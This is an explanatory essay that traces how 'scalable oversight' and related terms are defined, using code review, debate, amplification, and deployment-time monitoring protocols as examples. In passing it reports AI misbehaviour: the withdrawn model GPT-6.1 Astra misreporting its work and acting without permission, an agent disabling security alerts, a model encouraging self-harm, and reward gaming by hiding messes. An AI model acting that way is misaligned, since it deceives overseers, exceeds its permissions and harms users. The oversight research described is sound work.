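# Competing definitions of scalable oversight and related terms

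## Judging AI work that people cannot fully check

In AI safety research, "scalable oversight" refers to the problem of judging what an AI system does when people cannot check it properly on their own. Researchers also use the term for techniques meant to solve that problem. It entered the field in 2016 and gained a second influential definition in 2022. The related term "amplified oversight" is Google DeepMind's name for using AI to help humans judge AI outputs that they could not judge well alone. "Weak-to-strong supervision" means training a more capable model on labels produced by a less capable one. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's name for the task of getting AI systems that are far more capable than humans to do what humans intend. These terms overlap, and research groups distinguish them in different ways.

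In all of them, an *overseer* judges the work of an AI system, called the *overseen model*. The overseer can be a person, an AI system or a combination of the two.

### How human judgement enters training

A large language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a great deal of ability but no particular tendency to use it as its developers would like. Further training instills that tendency, and much of this training relies on human judgments.

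The simplest verdict is a *label*, where a person marks an output right or wrong or writes the answer the model should have given. Training then makes outputs like the approved ones more probable. People struggle to mark essays or computer programs consistently, so developers often ask instead for a *preference*, a judgment about which of two answers to the same request is better. A *reward* is a number that scores an output, and reinforcement learning is training that makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. It needs far more scores than people can supply by hand, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human judgments.

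Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) joins these pieces together:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and record which one they prefer.
2. The reward model learns to give the preferred output the higher score. In the usual formulation, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one request, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.
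3. The main model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards whatever scores well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

People judge outputs in the first step, and the other two steps extend their judgements to far more outputs. The reward model learns which answers are good only from the record of people's choices. If the judges tended to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the reward model will score confident answers highly and the main model will produce more of them.

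Developers can sometimes leave people out of the judging, for example by rewarding a program whenever it passes a set of automatic tests, though someone still has to decide what the tests should check. The labels, preferences or rewards that change a model during training are its *training signal*, whatever their source.

### A code review, and two ways for it to fail

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, to add a feature to its software. The agent writes the code, tests it in a sealed-off environment and submits a large change for approval. A reviewer must judge how good the change is and whether it contains a hidden vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

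The example follows one in the discussion beneath an online essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. According to that discussion, the reviewer may read the whole record of what the agent did, and needs to understand the relevant parts of the program, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change. The reviewer must understand the task well enough to judge how good this attempt is, but does not need to know the best way to write the change. Judging an attempt is often easier than doing the work, which is a large part of why people hope that a less capable overseer could keep up with a more capable model.

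A reviewer may miss a flaw in a model's code for lack of time. The reviewer reads the programming language fluently and would find the flaw in a week, but forty other changes are waiting and this one gets half an hour. A reviewer may also lack the competence to judge the code. Suppose the change replaces a standard encryption routine with a new one whose safety depends on mathematics that nobody on the team knows. Another week of reading would barely change the reviewer's verdict. The obstacle in this second case is the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the overseen model and an overseer who has no help.

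An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving reviewers more time and checking whether their verdicts improve. This requires *ground truth*, a correct verdict that the experimenter knows independently of the reviewer, for example from having planted a vulnerability.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the shortage of time to check AI work is a more central problem than people's inability to check it at all, and that researchers neglect the time problem. A developer has to oversee so many actions that each one gets only a small share of the budget. The first really dangerous systems may also not be much smarter than people. If a project spent its entire budget on examining one action of such a system, somebody would probably understand it, but on the ordinary budget per action, quite possibly nobody would. The essay concedes that the distinction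 disappears when an action is so subtle that no available amount of time would be enough to check it. It also divides the time problem into two: a review process may deliver too few verdicts, or it may deliver them too late, while the agent sits idle or after training has moved on.

Software companies already have the time problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies one company during a mandate to double its output. As AI-written changes grew to about 90% of the total, the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review, not by having reviewers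 read faster. The typical AI-written change was fairly small, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41 for other changes, so the number of changes probably mattered more than the occasional very large one.

That evidence comes from one company under an unusual order. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports milder results across public AI research code from 224 organizations. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show one. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

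*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of changes. This is a correlation in a survey with a 9% response rate, and the people with the worst backlogs may well be the ones who turn to AI review, so it cannot show that the tools are useless. It is still evidence against the idea that adopting one is enough to solve the problem. Of the respondents who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-written code, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In interviews, developers explained that AI now clears up many of the small defects. This arrangement suits a reviewer looking for a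 bad design better than one looking for a hidden vulnerability, because a vulnerability can be a matter of a few characters in the layer of code that the human has stopped reading.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security patches that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. The patches repeatedly contained the same few weaknesses: inefficient text-matching patterns, injection flaws that let an attacker's input run as a command, and path traversal flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Reviewers often missed these weaknesses and accepted the patches, but rejected other patches over minor issues. Textbooks cover all three weaknesses, so a lack of time or attention seems a more likely explanation than a lack of knowledge, but we can't tell from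 accepted patches alone whether reviewers would have caught the flaws with more time.

### The 722 manuscripts

Both shortages now appear together in a case from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which fall into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

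People can trust many of the proofs in this collection without following the arguments, because OpenAI released them in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. Such checkers are appealing partly because human review can fall short, which was a problem before AI. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

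By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and the rest depend on readers to check them. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the unformalized results could contain errors, and some did. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones, and that it revised 14 others. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the mistakes, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

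The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, finds it fairly reassuring that only three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn. He argues that plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would have found many more by now if the model's own checking were poor. He also notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. But a low count of known errors is little evidence that a manuscript is correct if nobody has worked through it, and there are hundreds to work through. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician cited by Infobae, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

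When hundreds of papers arrive on one day, people lack the time to check them. There are also signs that people lack the ability to check some of them, though these signs are harder to interpret. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The mathematics may have been beyond him, or the manuscript may just have been badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. It is difficult for a reader to tell which explanation is right, and a clearer exposition would help only if the writing was the problem.

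Machine checking confirms that a formal argument establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that these are the intended argument and statement. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The result therefore probably holds, but a reader who assumed that the Lean proof verified the paper would have been wrong. Similarly, when a coding agent's work passes all the tests, a reviewer still has to confirm that the tests check what was intended.

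### One phrase, four kinds of thing

"Scalable oversight" and related terms can name a problem, a method, a process or an observed phenomenon. In the code review, the problem is that the reviewer lacks the time or competence to judge the agent's changes well enough. A method would be to give the reviewer a second AI system that writes critiques of each change. The process is the daily work of reviewing, including its queues, its budget and the times when people skip the critiques. A phenomenon would be an observed result, such as an agent trained on a novice's verdicts writing better code than the novice could have recognised. "Weak-to-strong generalization" names roughly this kind of observation, and also the research that tries to produce it.

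Writers switch between these senses without noticing. The essay that supplied the code-review example opens by defining scalable oversight as "the problem of developing techniques" for assessing an AI system's actions, even when the system is very smart and knowledgeable. A sentence or so later it discusses the "value proposition" of scalable oversight, which now means the techniques, since a problem has no value proposition. The switch is harmless here because the reader can follow it.

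Using "scalable oversight" in different senses does harm when it leads people to argue. In the case of the agent that learned from a novice's verdicts, someone who uses the term for the problem will count the result as a contribution, since the company ends up with good code from an agent that its reviewers could not judge well. Someone who uses it for methods that improve the judging will not, because the novice judges no better than before. They may still agree about every fact in the case. Similarly, "scalable oversight failed" could mean that a technique did not help, or that a company had a sound technique but too few people to run it, and these two problems have very different remedies.

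Three disputes in the literature depend at least partly on such differences. The first is whether oversight means only supplying a training signal or also includes evaluating trained models and monitoring models in use. The second is whether "scalable oversight" covers methods that do not improve the overseer's flawed judgement but try to make the model learn the intended behaviour from it anyway. The third is what would count as solving the problem, given that the overseen models keep getting more capable.

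## Two meanings of "scalable", lower cost and greater capability

An older ambiguity in the word "scalable" underlies these disputes. Oversight can scale by getting more checking out of each hour of human attention, or by continuing to work as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. When the term appeared in 2016, it was about cost. The influential 2022 definition is about capability, although the paper that introduced it cites the 2016 paper for it. Later writers have often mixed the two meanings.

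### An objective that costs too much to check

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents with AI systems by where the design had gone wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, or may have the right one and still get bad behaviour because the system learned from poor data or did something dangerous while exploring. Scalable oversight deals with a situation between these, in which the designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it, such as by asking a person, but the evaluation is too expensive to carry out often.

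"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy when they walk in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals are only roughly accurate. A robot that hides a mess under the rug leaves no visible dirt, and the close inspection that would expose it rarely happens.

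The main framework that Amodei and colleagues offer for this is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. They drew heavily on an informal essay by one of the co-authors, Paul Christiano. It works roughly as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. One complete attempt is an *episode*.
2. A person fully evaluates a small fraction of the episodes, and the robot receives the true reward for those only. They may be a random sample, or the robot may request the evaluations that would teach it most.
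3. The robot compares the full evaluations with the cheap signals that it has for every episode, and learns which signals predict the true reward and when to trust them.
4. It uses those signals to estimate the missing rewards and trains on all the episodes.

Success still means a high true reward over all episodes, including those that nobody evaluated. The simplest approach would be to ignore the unevaluated episodes, but then the agent would learn very slowly. Ideally, it would learn almost as fast as if a person had evaluated every episode.

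Easily observed signals can help estimate the robot's success rate. Suppose it cleans 1,000 offices and leaves no visible dirt in 920. Users closely inspect a random 100. They see no dirt in 90 but approve of only 81, because the other nine have a mess under the rug. Judging by visible dirt therefore overrates the robot by 9 percentage points, and a fair estimate of its success across all 1,000 offices is 92% − 9% = 83%. In general, if R is the true reward and p is the reward predicted from the easily observed signal, the estimate is the average of p over all episodes plus the average of R − p over the inspected ones. The robot can also learn that a clean-looking floor is weaker evidence of success in a room with a rug, and ask for its next inspections there.

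Amodei and colleagues list several ways to use the unevaluated episodes. A system can train a model to predict rewards, similar to the reward model in RLHF, and rely less on predictions that are uncertain. It can also choose which rewards to ask for, such as those around events that look important. Unevaluated episodes still show how the environment behaves, so the system can use them to improve its model of the environment or its estimate of how much reward each situation will eventually lead to.

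"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions two approaches outside this framework. In *distant supervision*, people provide general facts or rough rules instead of judging individual decisions. For example, they might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it rewards itself, so people only have to evaluate the broad decisions. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's goals, just as that agent may not serve people's.

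The cost of oversight may come from the number of actions to check or from their speed. In their section on safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues consider having a person check an agent's potentially unsafe actions, but note that this runs into the scalable oversight problem because the agent may take too many such actions, or take them too quickly, for a person to check.

This account doesn't require the robot to be more capable than the user. A user with a few hours can tell whether the office is clean. The method depends on the user's ability to judge this, because the robot can learn which easily obtained signals to trust only if the full evaluations are right. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot trained this way would have little reason to hide messes, since hiding them would spoil the signals it uses to predict its true reward. This argument also assumes that the rare full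 evaluations are reliable.

### Tasks that people cannot judge

Two years later, Christiano and Dario Amodei were working on tasks for which no such reliable evaluation existed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a person can contribute. For some tasks, such as picking up a block, a person can show a robot what to do. For others, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body, a person can't demonstrate the task but can recognise when it is done well. For the hardest tasks, a person can't judge the result even after seeing it, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the flaw in the answer is too subtle.

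They propose *debate* for such tasks. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is trained to win. Honesty should be the winning strategy if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say is an empirical question.

The board game Go shows how this could help a weak judge. When AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people, proposes a move, only a player about as strong can tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with a countermove, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game, when a novice can count the score.

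Irving and colleagues also analyse debate with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 2^20, or about a million. One debater, Alice, states a total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A judge working alone would have to test about a million numbers.

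The judge in this theory is weak only in having little computing time, so limited capability and limited time are the same thing. This assumption is convenient for proving theorems but doubtful for people, who may not understand a question however long they study it. When they discuss practical matters, Irving and colleagues treat the two separately. They list the expense of human time as one of several complications and suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts so that people need not watch every debate.

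*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks or take in enough information to judge how well someone else does them. In the paper's method, *iterated amplification*, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of an AI model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the person can handle harder questions in the next round.

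Amplification is meant to extend what people can supervise, but in experiments on five toy problems it also needed less input from the supervisor. The model needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real problems. Christiano and colleagues say that, if everything goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of the person. Such a team can do far more work than one person, but its members are no cleverer, and amplification only helps with questions that a large enough team could answer.

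Leike, Krueger and colleagues, a group mostly at DeepMind, gave the two concerns different names in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They wanted their approach to be "scalable", meaning that it would keep working for agents with superhuman performance in many domains, and "economical", so that developers would have no incentive to train unaligned agents instead. For tasks too complex for a user to evaluate, they proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents from earlier rounds of training help the user evaluate the next agent.

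Leike and colleagues' approach assumes that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. They write that "easier" could refer to the labour or effort required, or to the number of insights required. These can differ a great deal. A company can buy more hours of labour, but it may not get the insight it needs however many hours it buys.

### The definition of 2022

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) brought these proposals together under the name "scalable oversight". It defines the term as the problem of how to supervise "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Under this definition, the system need only be superhuman at the task, not in general, and its overseers may still be better at some of the skills involved. The word "potentially" also covers cases where nobody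 knows for sure which side is more capable.

This definition sorts cases differently from the 2016 definition. A mediocre coding agent that produces far more changes than anyone can read creates a cost problem, but it does not outperform its reviewers. If a model produces a proof that no available mathematician can check, the problem is one of capability, even though there is only one proof.

The introduction to Bowman and colleagues' paper also defines scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. It cites Amodei and colleagues for this definition, although their 2016 section on scalable oversight does not mention human-level performance. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah are authors of both papers, so the citation is unlikely to be an outsider's misreading.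 More likely, the researchers kept a familiar name while their work moved on to harder cases. They also widened the problem to include models that intentionally mislead people.

Bowman and colleagues still included cost in their experiment, in the form of limited time. In one of its two tasks, they gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that would take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so that lack of time could stand in for lack of ability.

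### How the meanings merged

Some later papers keep only the capability meaning. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes the problem as developing a human feedback mechanism that scales to superhuman intelligence, and attributes this problem to Bowman and colleagues. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré ask how people can supervise AI systems that exceed human capabilities. Neither definition would cover the cleaning robot.

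*AI Alignment* (Ji et al., 2023), a survey, lists both difficulties. Frequent human evaluation is expensive and slows training, and some behaviour is inherently hard to evaluate, such as summarising books or writing complex code. But the survey's stated goal for scalable oversight mentions only keeping AI systems aligned with human intent, even when the systems surpass human expertise.

Putting both difficulties under one heading makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. The same survey covers an experiment in which Lee and colleagues used AI feedback instead of human feedback to train models to summarise texts. Human evaluators judged these models about as good as models trained on human feedback. This is good evidence that AI feedback can save money, but it does not show that AI feedback works where people cannot judge, because the experiment relied on people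 to judge the summaries.

Citations also mix up the two meanings. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe scalable oversight as the question of how to supervise AI systems whose capabilities may exceed those of a human or other weak evaluator, and cite only Amodei and colleagues (2016) at that point. The 2016 text is the right source for the name but not for this definition, because its remedies rely on the user being able to recognise a clean office. However, Overman and Bayati also write that AI systems may exceed people in speed and scale, as well as expertise, and the first two are close to the 2016 worry about actions that come too quickly or in too great a number.

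Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield use both definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Early on, they credit both Amodei and colleagues and the amplification paper with anticipating AI output beyond human comprehension. This description fits the amplification paper much better. Later they correctly describe the 2016 problem as making effective use of limited human oversight, and quote the 2022 definition beside it.

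They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. The claim about the literature is too strong if taken broadly, since the 2016 framework was a way to stretch a few human evaluations over many decisions. It is more plausible if scaling human oversight means that people must still understand the work, because an easily obtained signal that predicts a person's verdict does not give anyone that understanding. They propose that independent auditors sample pieces of research and have the people responsible explain them without AI assistance. Work on a sampled piece stops if those people can't explain it.

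### Five thousand hours for fifty thousand changes

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, argued for putting cost first in a 2024 essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He thinks of oversight as having both a quality and a cost. On this view, a technique is an advance if it delivers better verdicts for the same money, or equally good verdicts for less, even if it doesn't enable people to judge anything they couldn't judge before.

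Suppose a company's coding agents produce 50,000 changes in a year. A full review takes an expert 10 hours, so reviewing everything would take 500,000 hours, and the company has 5,000 expert hours available. It can review 500 changes fully or spend 6 minutes on every change.

Suppose also that 50 of the changes contain a vulnerability, and that a full review always finds it. Full reviews of a random 500 changes would find half a vulnerability on average, and none about 60% of the time. Six-minute reviews of every change would find more on average if each had more than a 1% chance of spotting a vulnerability when there was one.

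A random sample is much better at detecting common flaws than rare ones. If 5% of the changes had the same weakness, 500 full reviews would find about 25 cases. But if the reviews found no flaws, the company could only be about 95% confident that no more than 0.6% of its 50,000 changes, or 300, were flawed.

AI assistance could improve these numbers without judging anything that an expert could not:

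| How the company spends 5,000 hours | Changes reviewed | Vulnerabilities found, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of a random sample | 500 | 0.5 on average |
| Six minutes on each change, with a 10% chance of spotting a vulnerability | 50,000 | 5 on average |
| Full review of a random sample, with an AI assistant that cuts each review to 2 hours | 2,500 | 2.5 on average |
| Full review of the most suspicious changes, if an AI screen puts 40 of the vulnerabilities among them | 500 | 40 |

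The screen looks by far the best, but only because the example assumes it works. The company would still need to review some changes at random to find out what the screen misses.

Spending more also increases throughput more easily than it reduces latency. With ten times as many experts, the company could fully review 5,000 changes instead of 500. But each review would still take ten hours, so an agent would wait more than a working day for approval.

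The best way to divide the hours depends on how much a model learns from each verdict. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each one, developers might do best to collect far fewer verdicts and pay far more for each. In the example, that would favour 500 ten-hour verdicts over 50,000 six-minute ones. He compares the likely situation to that of researchers who write *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. These researchers can write jailbreaks, but each one takes so long that they can't test every new version of a model with a fresh batch.

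### When more time would not help

Suppose the 50 vulnerabilities rest on mathematics that none of the company's experts could ever follow. Even if the company found the 500,000 hours needed to review every change in full, it could still approve all 50. The methods that save review time would also work less well, because the screen would learn from the experts' verdicts that such changes are safe. In the formula for the cleaning robot, R itself would be wrong, and further inspections would not correct the estimate.

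Shlegeris concedes that his distinction disappears for actions this subtle, and he treats them as extremely expensive to oversee. Whether cost is the obstacle depends on what the overseer would do with more time. An expert who cannot follow the mathematics today might learn it in five years, in which case the obstacle is cost, though no company would pay it. A novice at Go could in principle play out every continuation of AlphaZero's move, but nobody will ever have time for that.

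The right kind of help can let people judge work that they couldn't judge even with more time. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference simple enough for the judge to check. If this works, the judge can quickly do a task that was previously impossible for them, so the same technique counts as progress in both senses of "scalable".

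In other cases, the overseer lacks information that neither more hours nor more expertise can supply, so spending more would not improve the verdict. The effects of an economic policy may take years to appear, however many people study it in the meantime. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Shlegeris may well be right about which problem will come up more often, at least while the most capable systems are not far ahead of experts. Code reviewers at software companies are overloaded, which supports his view. But a definition based on cost alone would leave out the cases where spending more achieves nothing, which are the cases debate and amplification were meant to address.

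Lack of time can also reduce reviewers' ability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of the concepts in a new programming library and their ability to read and debug code. If busy reviewers delegate more of their work to AI, the capability gap may widen because overseers lose skill as well as because models improve.

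### Weaker AI systems as overseers

As the problem has changed, so has the overseer. In 2016 the overseer was the robot's user, and the 2022 definition still refers to systems that outperform "us". *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) refers to "relatively weak overseers", and allows either for powerful models to give the feedback themselves or for strong critic models to assist human annotators. Overman and Bayati explicitly include smaller models and groups of imperfect evaluators among the weaker but trustworthy systems that might supervise stronger ones. They describe work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and a potentially misaligned model. Such a gap can exist between two AI systems even if neither is better than people at anything. Weak-to-strong supervision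 also pairs two AI systems when a less capable model supplies the labels.

AI systems had stood in for human overseers in experiments well before this. In the 2018 debate experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Existing systems were mostly weaker than people, which made it hard to study the oversight of stronger ones directly, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for greater ability. The ultimate aim was still to help a human judge, whereas the newer definitions allow the overseer itself to be an AI system.

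The choice of definition changes what counts as a solution in the code-review example. Suppose the company has a smaller, trusted model review all 50,000 changes in full. Time is no longer the problem, but the reviewing model is less capable than the model that writes the code, even if the experts could have understood every line. On the 2016 definition, the smaller model's verdicts are one more cheap signal, and the company must still compare some of them with its experts' verdicts. On the definition that Overman and Bayati use, the smaller model's verdicts can be the oversight itself.

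## Oversight as training signal, evaluation and monitoring

A company can use an expert's or a smaller model's judgments of a coding agent's work to change the agent, to decide whether to release it, or to keep a particular piece of code out of the product. Some researchers use "scalable oversight" mainly for judgments that change the agent, while others include release decisions and the blocking of individual actions.

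### What a company can do with a verdict

Suppose a reviewer finds a vulnerability in one of the agent's changes.

If the agent is still in training, the verdict becomes part of the training signal. The company gives the change a low reward, which makes the agent a little less likely to write similar code. The reward affects everything the agent writes afterwards, including changes that nobody will review. The vulnerable code itself hardly matters, since it never leaves the sealed-off environment.

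In *evaluation*, the company gives a trained agent a set of tasks, has reviewers judge the results, and uses the overall score to decide whether to release the agent. A bad result lowers the score but does not change the agent.

In *monitoring*, a reviewer or an automated judge checks the agent's changes while programmers are using the agent, and blocks the change with the vulnerability. This protects the product, but the agent may well write the same flaw again unless someone retrains it.

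OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of evaluation results. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission.

Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that switched off security alerts while working on a real internal task. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include the alerts.

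Some verdicts made during training are harder to classify as training signal, evaluation or monitoring. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI counts how often the model's behaviour raises misalignment flags and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. The flags influence the final model even if they don't enter the reward. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI also relies on monitoring during training to help contain models. It is therefore more reliable to classify a verdict by whether it changes the model, informs a decision about the model or stops an action than by when it is made.

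### Which use researchers have in mind

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that much of the work on scalable oversight, such as iterated amplification and weak-to-strong supervision, uses it to produce training signals. They instead study a person who must accept or reject an answer from a finished model.

In their method, the person asks the model for details and checks them, accepts the answer after enough successful checks, and rejects it after one failure. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, a schedule that breaks any of them fails at least 1 time in 20, however persuasively the model defends it. More checks catch more false claims, but also make it more likely that the person rejects a true claim by mistake. If the model answers every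 question adequately and the organiser does each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim survives ten checks only about 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a second AI model in place of the person, so they have not measured how reliable people would be.

Overman and Bayati also apply the term to systems in use, but with automated overseers and a long series of actions. They describe their approach as a "deployment-time method" and contrast it with modifying training. It works roughly as follows:

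1. The stronger agent proposes several actions and scores each by its own preferences. The options always include a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
2. Several weaker overseers score the same actions. An action's penalty is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.
3. The system chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score, Δ is the penalty and λ sets how cautious the system is.
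4. After seeing whether the action did harm, the system changes λ by η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm that the company will tolerate, and η controls how quickly λ moves.

If the company tolerates harm in 5% of actions, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05η. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one, which holds the long-run rate of harm to about 1 in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm settles at or below the target even if the agent works against its overseers, provided enough caution would make the system safe. In a test on coding tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned agent close to the target.

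None of this improves the agent, which would go back to following its own preferences if someone removed the overseers. The method also requires finding out whether each action did harm. That may be easy when a program crashes, but a hidden vulnerability can go unnoticed for months.

Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, is more interested in evaluation. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) says oversight has traditionally meant asking whether developers are training systems to match human judgements, or whether the systems are accurate on their tasks. She wants to oversee whole systems as people use them, by continually measuring how close they are to failure. She thinks even a model that matched human preferences perfectly would need this, because failures also depend on how the model fits into its surroundings.

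Transluce trains "investigator agents" to search for situations that bring out a specified behaviour. One agent found a message, written as if by a distressed user, that led a Qwen model to encourage self-harm. Researchers then have to estimate how often such a situation would arise in practice. Schwettmann adds that the measurements could help build better reward signals, so evaluation results may also be used in training.

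*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) already applied the term "scalable oversight" to systems in use. It introduces the term by noting that designers have limited resources to monitor an AI system's actions. Some actions are too fast or too complex to follow, and people often automate a task so that nobody has to watch it. The problem is therefore partly about monitoring, but the first remedy the paper offers is a training method, semi-supervised learning.

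Google DeepMind's researchers use their own term, "amplified oversight", for work that keeps people involved "for training, evaluation and monitoring". Their paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes handing some oversight to a cheaper AI system, which it calls a judge both when the system supplies rewards in training and when it monitors for dangerous actions afterwards.

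### The case for a training-only meaning

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, the best-known proposals, all aimed to train better models. A narrow definition keeps attention on their shared problem of teaching a model to do something well when people can't tell whether it has done so.

A monitor that blocked every vulnerable change would make the company's product safer, but its agent might still never produce a usable change. Counting monitoring as scalable oversight could therefore make the training problem look closer to a solution than it is. And if scalable oversight covers every occasion on which someone judges an AI system's behaviour, the term includes too much of AI safety to identify a specific research problem.

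But limiting the term to training excludes research that people ordinarily count as scalable oversight. The Google DeepMind researchers' review of debate experiments includes one by Khan and colleagues (2024), who did no further training of their models and measured whether debate helped weaker judges reach the right answer. Results like this may eventually improve a training signal, but they are also useful to a company that only wants to know whether to accept an agent's code. The company could use the same debate to decide whether to reward the agent, delay its release or block the change.

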